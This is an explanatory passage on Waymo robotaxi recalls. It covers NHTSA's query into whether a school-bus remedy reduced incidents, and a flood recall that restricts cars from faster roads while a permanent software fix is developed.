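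In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fix therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. If incidents fell from four a week to one, for example, there would be 36 in the nine weeks before the fix and 40 in the 40 school weeks after it, so most would still come after the fix. NHTSA needs the number of school-bus encounters in each period to tell how much the fix helped.

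The flood recall began when one empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. Waymo restricted operations the same day and decided on a recall four days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The restriction uses weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding is likely.

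Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. A long period without another flooded car would be good evidence that the restriction works, but little evidence of whether the software can now stop for deep water, because the restriction is designed to keep the cars away from it.
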